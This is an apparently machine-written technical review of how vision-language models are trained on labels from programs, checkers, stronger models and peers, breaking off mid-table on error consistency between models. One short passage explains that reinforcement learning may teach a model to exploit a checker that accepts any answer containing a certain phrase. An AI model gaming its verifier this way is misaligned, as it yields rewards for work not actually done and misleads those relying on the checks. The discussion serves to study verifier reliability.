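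Scoring each claim separately worked better than giving the whole record one verdict, because a record with one error and a record with five both get the same "no". Human judges rated 80.8% of claims correct before training, 87.6% after training with separate claim scores, and 85.0% after training with whole-record verdicts.

The score measures whether the recorded facts are true, but not whether any are missing. One chart of spending as a share of GDP ran to 2030, but the record stopped at 2023 because it had reached the limit of 24 values. The program added the three highest recorded values and got 14.4, which was too low. The fact check rejected this question, but only because the parser had also misread the last three values. If it had read them correctly, every fact would have passed and the sum would still have been wrong. Missing facts can also make counts, maximums and "no" answers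 wrong. For example, if the record leaves out a mug, the count will be too low even though every mug it lists is really there.

Comparison with human annotations suggests that training did not make the parser leave out more. A combined measure of accuracy and completeness rose by 5.0 points on photographs, 6.6 on charts and 7.4 on diagrams.

### How accurate are the computed labels?

Heakl and colleagues had people check the answers to 500 questions, 125 for each kind of image. They compared the programs with a majority vote over five answers and with a model judge that chose among the same five.

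| Source of the answer | Share of questions kept | Correct among those kept | Correct labels out of 500 questions | Wrong labels out of 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with fact check | 76.0% | 94.4% | 359 | 21 |
| Majority vote | 92.0% | 76.4% | 351 | 109 |
| Model judge | 90.8% | 82.2% | 373 | 81 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. The programs yield about as many correct labels as the vote and a fifth as many wrong ones. The vote keeps more questions, but wrong labels account for almost all of the difference.

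This comparison favours the programs somewhat, because all 500 questions are of kinds that the templates can ask. It doesn't measure how well voting works on open questions, which the programs can't label. The difference is still large enough to matter for questions about values, objects and arrows.

The fact check will also reject some good questions. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 2% of true claims and its errors are independent. A question that uses two facts then has a 96% chance of passing, but one that uses 24 has only 62%. Questions with long calculations are useful practice, but they are also the most likely to be wrongly rejected.

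### Gains in the trained model

Heakl and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL at three sizes and compared VQS with five other self-training methods on ten benchmarks. Three of these methods, VisPlay, EvoLMM and Vision-Zero, appeared earlier. Of the other two, iReasoner adds a reward for agreement between reasoning steps, and VISE rewards the model for finding the same region after a known change to the image.

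| Method | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model's average | 59.22 | 66.70 | 68.81 |
| VisPlay | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| EvoLMM | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| iReasoner | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Vision-Zero | +0.78 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| VISE | +1.01 | +1.04 | +0.66 |
| VQS | +3.18 | +2.32 | +2.43 |

Only VQS raised the score on every benchmark at every size. It also raised the average scores of three models from other families, but by less (1.51 to 1.84 points).

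MMMU and ScienceQA, a test of school science, account for about half of the total gain at 2B and 8B and two-thirds of it at 4B. On the other eight benchmarks, the 4B model gained 0.99 points on average, compared with 0.52 for VISE, a much smaller lead than the table implies. The choice of benchmarks also affects comparisons with the original papers' figures. VisPlay's largest gain was on a yes/no hallucination test that is not among these ten.

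The most helpful types of question required several steps. Questions about the difference between two chart values raised the solver's score by 7.4 points, and questions about connections in a diagram raised it by 5.8. Questions about whether an object exists lowered it by 0.2. Heakl and colleagues suggest that the seed model could already answer the simple questions reliably.

Skipping the parser's training lowered the 2B model's average the most, by 4.4 points. Leaving out the fact check lowered it by 1.5 points, and leaving out the blind gate by 0.6. Putting the questions in random order lowered it by 1.1 points compared with the best order, which starts each family of templates with the questions that need the fewest operations. Better labels therefore explain only part of the lead over the other methods.

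#### More rounds

The gain at 2B grew from 3.18 points after one round to 3.41 after two and 3.84 after three, on the same images. In each new round, the programs generate more questions and the solver answers each one eight times. If the share of correct answers is s, the question gets a weight of

$$w(s) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s - 0.5}{0.15}\right)^2\right)$$

A question that the solver gets right in four out of eight attempts has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.50 for three correct attempts and 0.06 for two. Questions that the solver always or never gets right have a weight of zero.

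VisPlay's questioner also aims for questions that the solver gets right about half the time, where the solver's voted labels are least reliable. In VQS the solver's uncertainty does not affect the label, so training can concentrate on these questions without making the labels worse. That may be why the gains kept growing. But three rounds are too few to show where the gains would stop, and the 0.23-point increase in the second round could partly be chance.

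### Is the checker independent?

The parser and the checker are the same model, so the checker may confirm the parser's mistakes. Heakl and colleagues tested this with 1,170 claims from the parser's records, plus 247 planted errors made by changing a number or a label. Their 2B checker rejected 244 of the 247, so it doesn't approve every claim it is given.

Planted errors are an easy test, though. A checker that mistakes one mug for two will reject the claim that there are five but accept the claim that there are two. Finding out whether it shares the parser's errors therefore requires testing it on errors the parser actually made.

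Figures elsewhere in the paper allow a rough estimate of how often the checker accepts the parser's wrong claims. By human judgement, 87.6% of the trained parser's claims were correct, but the checker accepted 94.4% of the parser's claims in the audit. If the two samples are comparable, the checker accepted at least 6.8 of the 12.4 wrong claims in every 100, or 55%, even if it accepted every correct claim. By contrast, it accepted only 1.2% of the planted errors.

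Heakl and colleagues also had four other models judge the same claims. Of the claims their checker accepted, at least two of the other models rejected 26.7% of those about diagram arrows and 8.3% of those about chart values, but none of those that an object exists. These disagreements don't prove that the checker was wrong, since the other models can be wrong too, but they are a reason to be careful with arrows and chart values. An arrow's direction depends on a small mark at one end, and misreading it reverses the answer to any question about what leads to what.

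A checker from a different family was not necessarily better. SmolVLM2-2.2B, a model of about the same size from another developer, disagreed with the others most often and accepted 5.7% of the planted errors, the highest share of the five. Two 8B models from different families agreed closely with each other. Heakl and colleagues conclude that an independent check needs a larger model.

### Why did fairly accurate labels make the solver worse?

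With an untrained parser, 86.8% of the computed answers were correct, compared with 76.4% for majority voting. Yet the 2B solver trained on the computed answers scored 58.0, 1.2 points below the seed model, while the methods based on agreement among the model's answers gained 0.26 to 0.45 points. Heakl and colleagues suggest that the 13.2% of computed answers that were wrong caused the drop, but this doesn't explain why majority voting, which produced more wrong answers, didn't lower the score.

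One likely reason is that the two methods make mistakes on different questions. Suppose the solver counts one mug correctly in seven of eight attempts, but the parser has recorded two, so the program gives "two" as the answer. GRPO then assigns an advantage of +2.65 to the one wrong attempt and −0.38 to each of the seven right ones, so training discourages something the solver could already do. The difficulty band doesn't remove this question, because one match in eight is enough to keep it. A vote would have labelled it correctly. When a vote is wrong, the solver was usually already giving the wrong answer most often, so training does less harm.

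Research on text models offers some support. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that the pattern of the errors matters more than how common they are. In one experiment, researchers replaced all of the labels with answers that the model had got wrong. This lowered the score on a mathematics test by only 9.0 points, although 16.4% of those "wrong" answers later proved to be right. Random errors mostly slow learning, while consistent errors tied to particular inputs can gradually reduce accuracy. A parser that always misreads one style of arrow would produce consistent errors in every question about diagrams with such arrows.

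Another possibility is that label accuracy was not the main difference. Heakl and colleagues also trained a parser on records that they had picked at random from its own output:

| Parser's training examples | Correct answers | Solver's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 58.0 |
| Records picked at random | 91.0% | 61.5 |
| Records accepted as a whole | 94.0% | 62.0 |
| Records with the best claim scores | 96.1% | 62.4 |

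From the first row to the second, accuracy rises by 4.2 points and the solver's score by 3.5. From the second row to the last, accuracy rises by 5.1 points but the solver's score by only 0.9, which suggests that the score depends on more than accuracy. The parser also checks facts, rewrites questions and makes the blind guesses, so training it may have changed which questions were kept as well as their answers.

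The methods in the comparison also differ in their questions and rewards, so a cleaner test would train three solvers on the same questions, one with labels from a vote, one with labels from a judge and one with labels from a program. Until someone runs that test, label accuracy measured on a sample is useful as a warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict how much a solver will gain.

### Calling tools during the check

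VQS uses programs in a fixed order. A more flexible approach lets the model choose its tools as it checks an answer. The model might crop and enlarge part of an image, read the text in it, or run a short program to redo a calculation.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0-VL*, have one model act as both solver and verifier. The solver works through a problem in steps and can call tools. The verifier then gives each step a score between −1 and 1 and a confidence between 0 and 1, and can call tools of its own. The reward for step t is

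$$r_t = \lambda_{\text{tool}} \cdot r(\text{tool}_t) + \text{score}_t \cdot \text{confidence}_t - \beta \cdot \text{KL}$$

where the first term rewards correct tool use and the last is a penalty meant to keep the model's two roles consistent with each other. A step with a score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.72. If the confidence is below 0.7, the model tries to repair the step, at a small cost in reward.

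Over three rounds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 57.3 to 65.5. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without tools, which averaged 53.1 on mathematics, compared with 59.4 with tools, and scored 86.2 on ChartQA, compared with 87.3. Tools seem to help far more with calculation than with reading charts. The version without tools lacked them for both solving and checking, so the comparison doesn't show how much they helped with checking alone.

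A tool can also give a wrong result if its input is wrong. In the geometry problem from Wu and colleagues' work, the model took a side of √45 feet to be 6 feet. A program given a side of 6 would correctly compute 6² = 36, and the verifier would have a tool result that supports the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues describe the method as free of external rewards, but its training relied heavily on outside help. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote the worked solutions for its 200,000 starting examples. A first stage of reinforcement learning then used outside signals of correctness for two passes over the data, while the self-rewarding stage lasted one. Some of the training problems also came from MathVerse, MathVista, WeMath and ChartQA, which are among the test benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the model checking its own work.

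#### Asking the tool a better question

Whether a verifier finds an error can depend on how it phrases its question. If a solution states that a graph is a parabola, a model asked "Is the graph a parabola?" may agree. *TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier to ask an open question instead, such as "What is the shape of the graph?" A tool responds based on the image, and the verifier compares the answer with the solution.

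They had good reason to focus on perception. Of the 57 steps they examined that an earlier verifier had misjudged, 35.1% involved a false statement about the image that it had missed. But the benefit of their approach looks modest. On a test of finding errors in solutions, their 8B verifier scored 61.7, compared with 61.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B without special training and 60.5 for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

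Heakl and colleagues describe the fact check in VQS as a series of yes/no questions, but in their worked examples the checker reads values from the chart image. Reading the values seems safer for numbers, because a checker that has to read 5.4 from the chart itself can't just agree with an incorrect 4.8.

Calling a tool for every step takes a lot of computation when a pipeline has to check many long solutions. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extracts a list of facts from the image once and compares every solution with it. The solver states which visual fact each step relies on, and the method gives each of these facts a support score between 0 and 1. It combines the scores with a geometric mean, so one unsupported fact lowers the result sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 have a geometric mean of 0.34, compared with an ordinary average of 0.62. When the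 result is low, the method shrinks the rewards for steps that depend on the image towards zero, which treats those steps as uncertain instead of wrong.

Their verifier scored 67.5 on the same test as TIM-PRM. The more they corrupted the extracted facts, the worse the results became, which is good evidence that the verifier's performance depended on the facts themselves. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, supplied the examples for training the extractor. They used the verifier only to choose among finished answers, so its value as a source of training labels is still untested.

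### Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections

Different tools make different kinds of mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found that programs that compare an answer with a reference rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In mathematics, these programs accepted between 86% and 93% of correct answers. In general science, where answers can take more forms, they accepted only 35% to 58%. Model judges and software tests more often accept wrong answers. On one mathematics test, a model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based program accepted none.

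VQS rewards the solver only for an exact match, so it can reject correct answers. For example, the answer to one of its questions is "Bill Gates, Warren Buffett and Mark Cuban", and a solver that names the same people in a different order may get no credit. Formatting instructions reduce the problem for numbers and single words, but lists and descriptions need a looser comparison.

An object detector may accept a wrong count of "two" because it counts a mug's reflection in a window as a second mug. It may also reject a correct count because it misses a mug half hidden behind a kettle. Text recognition has similar trouble with small print, unusual fonts and overlapping labels.

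If the errors are random, Gupta and Joshi show that a single number describes their effect on training:

$$J = 1 - (\text{share of wrong answers accepted}) - (\text{share of right answers rejected})$$

A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 0.7, so the training signal is 70% as strong as with perfect labels. The model learns nothing if J is zero and learns the wrong thing if J is negative. In one experiment with a text model, reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered J to 0.2, but the final score was 72.0, compared with 75.9 for clean rewards. A positive J doesn't guarantee successful training, however, since a different model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed.

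The formula does not cover errors that a model can learn to trigger. If a checker accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, reinforcement learning may teach the model to use that phrase. A low error rate at the start offers little protection against this. More data and training can make up for part of the loss from random errors, but when a tool makes consistent errors, it is better to fix it or stop using it for the kind of question where they occur.

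### Questions that no tool covers

Some pipelines choose tools according to what the answer contains. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) describes a verifier that looks for points in an image, time segments in a video, reasoning and a final answer. It scores each part it finds with a suitable function and combines the results. One pipeline can then check more kinds of answers, but each part still needs a function that can score it.

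A verifier can return no verdict when none of its checks apply. *VeriCUA* (2026) inspects the application to check whether an AI agent has completed a task on a phone or computer. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, it gave a verdict in 82% of cases, and 95.1% of those verdicts were correct. A vision-language judge gave a verdict in every case, and 78.4% were correct. VeriCUA wrongly accepted 7.7% of the failed tasks, compared with 15.4% for the judge, but part of this difference comes from counting undecided cases as failures. In training, it would be better to leave undecided cases out than to penalise an agent that may have succeeded.

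Leaving out the questions a tool cannot check changes the mix of training data. Suppose a pool contains equal numbers of questions about charts and photographs, and the tool can check 95% of the chart questions but only 50% of the photograph questions. About two-thirds of the training data will then be about charts. A developer can correct the balance by sampling more photographs, but this only adds more photograph questions of the kinds the tool can check.

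Many useful questions can't be checked this way. A program can't determine which of two accurate captions is clearer, why a cartoon is funny, or whether a shadow on a scan needs a doctor's attention. A detector trained on common objects won't distinguish two similar species of bird. Labels for these questions have to come from people or another model.

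## Labelling with another model

For questions that no tool can check, another model can supply labels in three ways. The example is again the photograph of one mug, with a model that usually answers "two".

The other model can write the answer, "There is one mug on the table", and the trained model then learns to imitate it. The trained model can learn facts and reasoning steps this way that it would never have produced by itself, but it can also pick up the other model's wording and mistakes.

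Alternatively, the trained model can write several answers and the other model can rank them. The ranking only compares answers the trained model can already produce, so if none of them is correct, the trained model gets no correct answer to learn from.

The other model can also correct an answer token by token. The trained model writes the answer, and the other model gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position. Training then moves the trained model's probabilities towards these. The trained model learns how the other model would continue from the trained model's own words, even when those words are already wrong.

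Early open vision-language models such as LLaVA (2023) relied on data written by GPT-4. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the wide gap between commercial and open models at the time. VLFeedback followed, using GPT-4V to rank other models' answers. *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists results in which training LLaVA-1.5-7B on 80,000 VLFeedback examples raised scores by 0.7 points on each of two general benchmarks, but lowered them by 0.3 on a third, 0.6 on ScienceQA and 2.2 on POPE, a yes/no test of hallucination.

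### RLAIF-V: a stronger labeller and a self-labeller

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether open models could do the ranking. They ran the same method once with a stronger open model as the labeller and once with the model being trained labelling its own answers.

1. The model answers a prompt several times with the same settings but different random seeds. The answers therefore share a style and differ mainly in what they state.
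2. A language model splits each answer into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions.
3. Each claim becomes a yes/no question. "There is a spoon beside the mug" becomes "Is there a spoon beside the mug?"
4. The labeller answers each question from the image. If it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes", it rejects the claim.
5. The answer with fewer rejected claims is the better one of a pair. The model trains on at most two pairs per prompt with DPO.

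They repeated this for four rounds, with 4,000 prompts in each.

Counting the rejected claims in each answer worked better than calculating the percentage rejected. Suppose a short description contains four claims, one of them wrong, and a long one contains ten, two of them wrong. The short description ranks higher by count, but it ranks lower by percentage (25% wrong against 20%) even though it has fewer errors. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs produced by counting and 83.3% of those produced using percentages. Counting is biased towards short answers, so Yu and colleagues removed pairs with very short preferred answers until the average difference in length was below one word.

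The table shows the share of answers with hallucinations on Object HalBench, a test for invented objects in descriptions, and on MHumanEval, where people judge 146 answers. MMStar is a general test where higher scores are better.

| Model | Labeller | Object HalBench | MHumanEval | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | none | 54.5% | 67.1% | 33.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, after | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 10.5% | 44.5% | 35.4 |
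| OmniLMM-12B, before | none | 19.4% | 52.7% | 39.7 |
| OmniLMM-12B, after | itself | 4.5% | 35.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | none | 12.6% | 53.4% | 51.6 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B ended with fewer hallucinations than the model that labelled its answers. This is possible because the labeller only has to check one claim at a time, which is easier than writing a whole description without a mistake. But LLaVA-1.5-7B gained little of the labeller's broader ability, improving by 2.1 points on MMStar and remaining 16 points behind. Ranking probably taught it mainly to leave out doubtful details, rather than anything new about images.

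The two runs do not show that a model labels its own answers as well as a stronger model would, because the seed models differ in size and in how much they hallucinated at the start. OmniLMM's initial hallucination rate on Object HalBench was about a third of LLaVA-1.5's. The self-labelled run also used a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on examples from the 70-billion-parameter version, to split the answers and write the yes/no questions. This model never saw the images, so it could not judge the claims, but its use means the pipeline was not strictly self-contained.

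### How much does the labeller matter?

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison of labellers. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on equal amounts of data from different sources. Before this training, 54.5% of the model's answers on Object HalBench contained hallucinations.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs that people agreed with | Answers with hallucinations after training |
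|---|---|---|
| 34B labeller, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| 34B labeller, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| 12B labeller, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| VLFeedback, ranked by GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Splitting answers into claims made the largest difference. Training achieved almost nothing when the 34B labeller scored whole answers against a long list of criteria, and it worked far better when the 12B labeller checked claims. A stronger labeller also helped. When both models checked claims, training with the 34B model's labels left considerably fewer hallucinations than training with the 12B model's. The agreement figures are less reliable than the hallucination rates. They are consistent with samples of only about 30 pairs, in which case 96.7% and 90.0% differ by two pairs.

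Collecting and labelling the answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B took 48 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and training took 6 hours. For OmniLMM, which labelled its own answers, data collection and labelling took 50 hours and training took 8, so self-labelling saved no time.

People agreed with GPT-4V's rankings in VLFeedback slightly more often than with the 12B labeller's, but training on VLFeedback worked slightly less well. This is probably because other models had written its answers.

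### Why better answers can teach less

Yu and colleagues compared human corrections with model-ranked answers using RLHF-V, a dataset in which people had corrected the hallucinations in models' answers. After training on the human corrections, LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 28.5% of its answers. The rate was 10.1% when it trained instead on its own answers to the same prompts, ranked by the 34B model. Replacing only the preferred answers with the human corrections raised the rate to 25.7%, although the human text was more accurate.

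This may be because DPO's loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, whatever the reason. Suppose people write the preferred answers, such as "A mug sits on the table", and the model writes the rejected ones, such as "The image features two mugs". Learning the human phrasing lowers the loss on nearly every pair, while learning to count mugs lowers it on only a few. If both answers begin with "The image features", the probabilities of those words cancel out, and training has to act on the words that differ, "one" and "two".

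The source of the rejected answers also matters. None of the rejected answers in RLHF-V came from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and about two-thirds came from Muffin and LLaVA-1.0, which tend to hallucinate on different kinds of question than LLaVA-1.5-7B does. Much of the training therefore discouraged mistakes that LLaVA-1.5-7B seldom made. Answers sampled from the model itself contain its current mistakes if the pipeline collects new answers each round.

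### When written answers teach more

Ranking depends on the model producing a good answer often enough. If a model tends to describe a spoon that isn't in the image, one of ten sampled descriptions may well leave it out. But if a model has only a 1% chance of solving a geometry problem, ten samples contain a correct solution only about 10% of the time, and ranking can't help when none of them is correct.

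Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, tested the two uses of a stronger model that don't have this limit. The student was Qwen3-VL-2B and the teacher was Qwen3-VL-8B. In one version, the teacher wrote solutions and the student imitated those with a correct final answer. In the other, the student wrote the solutions and the teacher corrected them token by token. With π for the student's probabilities, τ for the teacher's, and N for the number of tokens in the student's answer y, the loss in the second version is

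$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \sum_{v} \pi(v \mid y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi(v \mid y_{<t})}{\tau(v \mid y_{<t})}$$

where v runs over every token that could come next. Suppose the student has written "The number of mugs is" and gives "two" a probability of 0.6 and "one" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at that position is 0.75. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, it falls to 0.04. No one has to mark the finished answer as right or wrong, but the teacher must reveal its probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

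The results with all the training questions were as follows:

| Model | ChartQA accuracy | Geometry3K accuracy | Geometry3K solutions finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 66.8% | 36.6% | 65% |
| After imitating written solutions | 84.0% | 47.8% | 76% |
| After token-by-token correction | 82.5% | 41.1% | 64% |
| Teacher | 84.4% | 57.0% | 78% |

On charts, the student nearly matched its teacher after imitating about 2,400 solutions. This is strong evidence that a student can learn a great deal from written answers, though the training questions came from the same benchmark as the test, and human answers were used to choose which solutions to keep. Token-by-token correction needed fewer questions. With 300, it reached 82.6%, compared with 79.9% for imitating written solutions, or 81.6% when imitation ran for a better-chosen number of steps.

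Geometry was harder because the teacher often ran out of space before giving an answer. The filter on written solutions removed these cases, but token-by-token correction had no such filter. Yang, Yan and colleagues let the teacher take over where a corrected student had run out of space, and the teacher finished only 3% of the solutions. When they applied token-by-token correction to a student that had already learned from written solutions, the share of problems it finished fell from 76% to 62%, which undid its earlier gain.

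Filtering gave most of its benefit even without an answer key. With 900 problems, students that imitated every finished solution, right or wrong, scored 47.3%, compared with 48.1% for those that imitated only correct ones and 44.5% for those trained without a filter. The set of finished solutions was larger than the set of correct ones, which may have made up for some of its errors.

A stronger teacher did not help in this case. On 300 chart questions, a 32-billion-parameter teacher was slightly more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one (85.8% against 84.4%), but its student scored 81.2%, while the smaller teacher's student scored 82.6%. The difference between the students could be chance. Published models show no clear pattern either. Three models trained with supervised data or a stronger teacher averaged 36.0, 36.1 and 38.4 on the five mathematics benchmarks that Wu and colleagues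 used, and only the one that scored 38.4 beat the group's self-trained models. The training data differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the teacher's effect.

Token-by-token correction also has a problem specific to images. In "There is one mug on the table", most of the words would fit many pictures, so a student can match the teacher on most tokens without looking more carefully. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) argues formally that a loss comparing predictions does not constrain the visual evidence behind them. *Visual-Advantage On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) addresses this by having the teacher score the student's answer twice, once with the original image and once with the image's fine detail destroyed. The method gives more weight to tokens whose probability depends on that detail, and it beat ordinary token-by-token correction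 on every benchmark tested. *VC-OPD* (2026) weights tokens in a similar way, using an altered image for the second pass.

### Peers that label for each other

A stronger model isn't always available, but models of similar strength may be able to correct each other if they make different mistakes. Hernandez and colleagues trained a panel of three vision-language models that share an image network but use different language models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Vicuna-7B).

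Three models each answer a question 15 times, and all three score the 45 answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, helpfulness and three other qualities. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a pair if, on a scale from 0 to 1, the highest average is at least 0.85 and exceeds the lowest by at least 0.75. All three models then train on the pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen reference model.

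Over three rounds, the average score on 15 benchmarks rose from about 48 to about 57. Fine-tuning the Vicuna-based model on the datasets' own answers to the same 900,000 questions gave an average of 54.0. Hernandez and colleagues describe those answers as short and noisy. The panel's labels were probably not more accurate, but they came with rejected answers and longer explanations.

The Vicuna-based model gained an average of 16.5 points on the four benchmarks whose training sets were part of the data mixture, and 7.2 points on the other eleven. On RealWorldQA, a test of everyday scenes, it lost 1.8 points. Each round took about 80 hours to collect data and 10 hours to train each model, on eight A100s.

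A panel of models writes answers as well as ranking them, and the preferred answer can come from any member. A test without training suggests that both the writing and the ranking matter. Results were worse when one model wrote all the answers and the panel only chose among them than when all three models wrote. The chosen answers were better when larger models did the scoring, but Hernandez and colleagues did not train on those choices.

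#### Exchanging votes

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler exchange. Two models each answer the same question eight times, and each model's majority answer becomes the other's label. In the mug example, a model that mostly answers "two" gets no reward for those answers if its partner's majority answer is "one".

They analyse a simplified case in which answers are either right or wrong and both models learn at the same rate. A model that learns from its own votes ends up always right if it starts with more than a 50% chance of being right, and always wrong if it starts with less. Let p_A and p_B be the two models' starting chances. If they learn from each other,

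$$p_A + p_B > 1 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{both end up right}, \qquad p_A + p_B < 1 \ \Rightarrow\ \text{both end up wrong}$$

If the two models start with chances of 0.9 and 0.2 of answering correctly, exchanging votes leads the weaker model to learn the right answer. If they start at 0.6 and 0.3, the exchange leads the stronger model to learn the wrong answer, although it would have learned the right one alone. When the models disagree, both learn the answer of the more consistent one. If every combination of starting chances were equally common, exchanging votes would give the same average accuracy as voting alone, so the exchange improves accuracy only if the models tend to be more consistent when they are right.

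The table gives their averages on four visual mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained with InternVL3.5-2B, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with InternVL3.5-8B, on two sets of questions.

| Model | Questions | Seed model | Own vote | Partner's vote | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | open-r1 | 39.7 | 42.4 | 43.4 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MMR1 | 39.7 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | open-r1 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 47.9 | 48.1 |
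| InternVL3.5-2B | MMR1 | 43.5 | 47.9 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open-r1 | 51.9 | 48.0 | 54.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMR1 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 53.6 | 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | open-r1 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MMR1 | 71.4 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 74.0 |

Training on the partner's votes worked better than training on the model's own in six of the eight cases, but almost all of the benefit went to the weaker partner. The Qwen models gained 2.6 points on average over training on their own votes, and the InternVL models only 0.1. The largest difference, 6.5 points, came mainly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B getting worse than the seed model when trained on its own votes. Its partner started almost 20 points ahead, so this pair is more like a teacher and student than two peers.

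Training two models takes more computation than training one, so Yang, Bian and colleagues also trained each model in a pair on its own votes and pooled the two models' answers. The pairs that had exchanged votes still scored 2.0 to 3.1 points higher.

Their experiments with text models show more clearly why the choice of partner matters. Before training, exactly one of the two models was right on 29% to 31% of problems when the partners came from different families, and on 19% to 25% when they were identical. Across twelve runs, pairs that agreed less often at the end of training tended to beat self-voting by more, with a correlation of 0.88. A weaker model could also help a stronger one. Qwen2.5-7B started at 50.4 and reached 54.9 when trained on its own votes, 57.4 with a 3-billion-parameter model from its own family, and 58.2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 44.7.

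### Swapping the judge

Two studies of text models replaced a self-judge with an outside judge and kept everything else the same, which is the most direct test of what an outside judge adds. They reached different conclusions. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with itself as judge and with outside judges of up to 30 billion parameters. The larger judges gave only marginally better results on four benchmarks of open-ended answers, including medical and scientific ones. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judge model with 6 or 13 billion parameters, and concluded that self-judging may have no advantage over a stronger judge. The paper's own training method beat ordinary self-rewarding with either kind of judge.

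Images do not necessarily make an outside judge more useful. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studies robot controllers that improve by training on their own attempts. After each round, a judge helps decide whether to keep the new version or return to the old one. When the judge was a classifier trained inside the loop, the decision matched that of a true test of success in 35 of 38 rounds. The paper also tried five outside judges, four general vision-language models and a robot reward model, and none matched in more than 27 rounds. The largest, Qwen3-VL-32B, accepted the fewest failed attempts but also rejected 31% of the successful ones, and its decisions matched in 26 rounds. However, updating the loop's classifier on data without any failures made it unreliable, which could not happen to the outside judges.

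A judge's training for the task may therefore matter more than its size. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, built a judge from the same model they wanted to train. They froze the model's weights and added a small set of new ones, which they trained to recognise correct answers on labelled data from other datasets. The judge then scored the model's answers to unlabelled questions. An answer x gets the score

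$$z(x) = s(x) + w \log f(x)$$

where s is the logarithm of the judge's odds that the answer is correct, f is the share of samples that give the answer, and w is 1 for naming objects in images. GRPO uses a reward that rises with this score.

For one picture of a hummingbird, the model output "bird" in 21 of 32 samples and "hummingbird" in 4. The correct answer wins if the judge's odds for it are more than 5.25 (21/4) times its odds for "bird". They were, and after training all 32 samples were "hummingbird". When the reward depended on frequency alone, all 32 were "bird". This judge can overturn a clear majority, unlike the frozen judge that Wu and colleagues used.

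On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 26.2% of the objects correctly before training. Rewarding frequent answers lowered this to 16.2%, and adding the judge raised it to 36.9%. Training with the judge also gave the best results on all eight question-answering benchmarks, including four that supplied no training data. The largest lead was on ChartQA, where the model trained with the judge scored 85.9% and the best method without it scored 65.6%. Much of that gap may come from answer format, because other researchers measured the same model at 84% to 86% on ChartQA before training.

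## What another model passes on besides labels

A peer or stronger model that labels training data also passes on its own mistakes and preferences, and its labels often come with the provider's conditions of use. A self-contained pipeline avoids some of this, but its components can still share mistakes, and its seed model has already been shaped by earlier training.

### Measuring shared errors

The share of questions on which two models agree is a poor measure of how much their mistakes overlap, because accurate models agree mostly on questions they both get right. If two models each answer 95% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of them.

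Error consistency is a measure that corrects for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use it as their starting point. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp the share that their accuracies a₁ and a₂ alone would predict:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \qquad k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

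A k of 0 means the errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and a k of 1 means both models fail on exactly the same questions. The table shows four possibilities for a model and a verifier that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, which makes c_exp 0.68.

| Both wrong | Both right | c_obs | k | Model's 20 errors that the verifier gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 20 |
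| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 | 16 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 8 |
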